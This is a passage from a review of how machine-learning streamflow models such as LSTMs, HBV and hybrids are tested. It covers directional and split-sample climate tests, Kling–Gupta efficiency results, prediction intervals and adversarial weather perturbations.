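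Two energy tests have a similar problem. They check whether a model's water and energy budgets agree, for example whether the heat it uses for evaporation matches the amount of water that evaporates. All three ordinary models with scores on these tests failed. HydroTuring supplies one value for net radiation, but an adapter may calculate another. If the test supplies 100 watts per square metre and the model uses 90, the model can fail even if it conserves energy. Li and colleagues therefore treat these results as provisional.

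To find the cause of a failure, the tester can change the suspected part of the test and keep the relation the same. If an attribute is missing, the tester can run the model with several plausible values. If the model fails with all of them, the choice of value is probably not the cause. If the catchment is unfamiliar, the tester can repeat the test on a real one from the training data, where a failure is much harder to attribute to strange inputs. Li and colleagues plan such a comparison, with generated weather on real catchments. These include four in the United States: a mountain catchment with deep snow, a rainy one near the coast, one on porous limestone and one in lowland farmland.

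The cause of a failure matters more to a developer than to a user. If a water authority needs predictions for conditions like those in the test, a failure is a good reason not to rely on the model, whether the cause is a missing physical law or a lack of training data. The developer has to know the cause, because more varied data might correct the second problem but not the first. A failure on a catchment unlike any real one matters less to the user, who will never apply the model there.

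### Does a pass predict accuracy in a new climate?

The most direct evidence would come from testing the model on conditions outside its training range where researchers know the right answer. They can do this by dividing a long record by climate, for example by training the model on the cold years and scoring it on the warm ones. Hydrologists call this a differential split-sample test.

Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, did this with 918 catchments in and around the Alps. They compared an LSTM, HBV and a hybrid in which a neural network sets HBV's parameters. They trained the models on 1960 to 1990 and tested them on 2000 to 2023, when the typical catchment was 1.4 °C warmer. They also scored the models separately on each catchment's five warmest years, which were typically 2.0 °C warmer than the training period. Each score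 came from catchments left out of training, where HBV used parameters from similar catchments elsewhere.

Bohl and colleagues used the Kling–Gupta efficiency, among other scores:

KGE = 1 − √((r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²).

Here r is the correlation between predicted and measured flow, α compares how much the two vary, and β is the predicted mean divided by the measured mean. A perfect model scores 1.

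| Model | 1960–1990 | 2000–2023 | Five warmest years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Hybrid | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| HBV | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The LSTM lost the most accuracy, mainly because it predicted too little water and the wrong amount of variation. Its β fell from 0.99 in the cold period to 0.94 in the warm one. The next table compares its predicted changes in flow since 1960–1990 with the measured changes.

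| Flow and period | Measured change | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flow, 2000–2023 | −4.6% | −8.5% |
| Mean flow, five warmest years | −9.4% | −12.6% |
| High flows, 2000–2023 | −3.6% | −7.0% |
| High flows, five warmest years | −9.7% | −13.4% |

The LSTM got the direction right in every row, so it would have passed a sign test, but for 2000–2023 it predicted almost twice the measured fall in mean flow. This error resembles the excessive water loss predicted around the Great Lakes, which Wi and Steinschneider could not check against measurements. The European result supports their concern, but it comes from different networks and rivers, and rainfall and other conditions changed along with temperature.

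The hybrid and HBV matched the measured changes well, but HBV predicted the flow itself least accurately in every period. A model can therefore respond correctly to climate change and still predict flow less accurately than other models. Planners need the correct response to estimate how much a river will decline, while forecasters need accurate flow predictions.

The hybrid's result may look slightly better than it should, because Bohl and colleagues let its network choose new values for the fixed parameters in the warm period. The hybrid and HBV also had no clear advantage in catchments where more than 30% of precipitation fell as snow. All three models lost similar amounts of accuracy there, and they lost more than in rainy catchments.

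Two smaller pieces of evidence also support this. *Assessing rainfall-runoff models for climate change* (Behfar, Booij and Nourani, 2024) compared two conceptual models with two AI models and found that the conceptual models did better when the training and test climates differed. *Exploring the applicability and reliability of machine learning tools in streamflow forecasting* (Lewkebandara) found that an LSTM predicted very well in a stable climate but became biased when precipitation patterns changed.

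Neither these studies nor those by Reichert, Li and their colleagues link a model's pass rate on directional tests to its later error in a different climate, so we still don't know whether passing predicts accuracy outside the training range. It may not, since Yang and Chui found no correlation between accuracy and consistency in their flood models.

The data for such a study exist. Researchers could train several dozen models on the cold years, run directional tests using only those years, and compare the pass rates with the errors after 2000. They would also have to account for each model's ordinary held-out accuracy, because a pass rate is useful only if it improves on predictions made from that accuracy alone. They should measure errors in the predicted change in flow as well as in the flow itself, since the European results suggest that the two can rank models differently.

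A split record cannot show how well a model predicts flow in a climate much warmer than today's, but researchers can test this by replacing the real river with a simulated one. They run a process-based model with present-day weather, train networks on the simulated flow, and then run both the process-based model and the networks in a climate 4 °C warmer. The simulation supplies the correct flow in the warmer climate, so researchers can measure each network's error and check whether the networks that passed directional tests had smaller errors. Climate researchers already evaluate emulators against simulations in this way.

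However, if the equations behind a simulated river leave out changes in vegetation, the experiment cannot show whether the network would handle those changes correctly. The simulation might also be easier to learn than a real river, whose records contain measurement errors. Repeating the experiment with several different simulated rivers would at least show whether the result depends on one set of equations.

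### Other ways to check a model

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 90%. *Uncertainty Quantification of Machine Learning Models* describes PI3NN, a method that uses three neural networks to calculate such intervals for an LSTM's river-flow predictions. PI3NN can also detect inputs unlike the training data, so that the model does not appear too confident about them.

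Prediction intervals give a warning even when nobody knows which way the output should move, so they can cover realistic combinations of rain and warming that have no directional test. But they can miss a wrong response. Suppose a model predicts a flow of 4.0 mm per day, give or take 1.0, and raises this to 4.2 mm when the air warms. If the true flow falls from 4.0 to 3.9 mm, both intervals contain the true value even though the model predicted a change in the wrong direction.

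Disagreement between training runs is another common measure of uncertainty, and it has the same weakness. Reichert and colleagues trained five LSTMs on catchments below 1,000 m, and the five mostly shared the wrong response to warming. Someone who looked only at how much they differed might have felt confident about the wrong sign. The problem appeared when the researchers also changed the training catchments.

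Detecting unfamiliar inputs doesn't replace a directional test. Warming a lowland river by 1 °C produces temperatures common in other American catchments, so a detector might well accept the input that led the LSTM to the wrong response. It might also flag an input on which the model does well. A detector is most useful for deciding where to run directional tests and how to interpret them.

A further check looks for small changes in the input that do the most damage. The study of German catchments did this for an LSTM and HBV with the fast gradient sign method:

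x′ = x + ε · sign(∂J/∂x).

Here x is the original weather, x′ is the changed weather, J is the model's error against the measured flow, and ε is the size of the change. The derivative shows whether raising an input on a given day would increase or reduce the error. If the model already predicts too much flow, for example, the method will usually add rain. It changes each day's rain, temperature and PET by the same number, in whichever direction increases the error.

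In the main experiment, ε was 0.2, meaning 0.2 mm of rain or PET and 0.2 °C. This is small compared with the uncertainty in the data, since daily rainfall in the German data set typically differs from gauge measurements by 1 to 2 mm. The table shows the median KGE for the 1,347 catchments.

| Model | Original weather | Changed weather |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.833 | 0.728 |
| HBV | 0.681 | 0.517 |

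The LSTM lost less accuracy than HBV and still scored higher with the changed weather than HBV did with the original. The researchers checked whether the LSTM's loss was smaller only because it started from a better score. Among catchments where a model's original KGE was between 0.8 and 0.9, the median loss was 0.075 for the LSTM and 0.117 for HBV, and the LSTM also lost less in every lower group. Both models' errors tended to grow more in dry catchments.

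This ranking differs from the result of the lowland warming test by Reichert and colleagues, which HBV passed and their LSTM failed. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different versions of both models in different countries and measured different things. A model is robust if its predictions change little when its inputs are disturbed, but it passes a directional test only if its predictions change in the correct direction. A model that always predicted the same flow would be perfectly robust, and an LSTM near its ceiling would seem robust to extra rain because its predictions would barely change.

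According to the German study, nobody knows how strongly a real catchment would respond to these small changes, so the models' robustness could be a "feature" or a "bug". The study suggests metamorphic tests to check whether the sign and size of each response are physically plausible. It leaves larger changes and unfamiliar inputs to future work, so the LSTM's advantage does not show that it would extrapolate better.

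A tester could also combine the two methods by searching for small changes to the source case that minimize the margin of a directional test. The search would need no measured flow, so it could start from weather outside the training range. It could reveal, for instance, that a model responds correctly to warming in the original record but not when the week before had slightly less rain.
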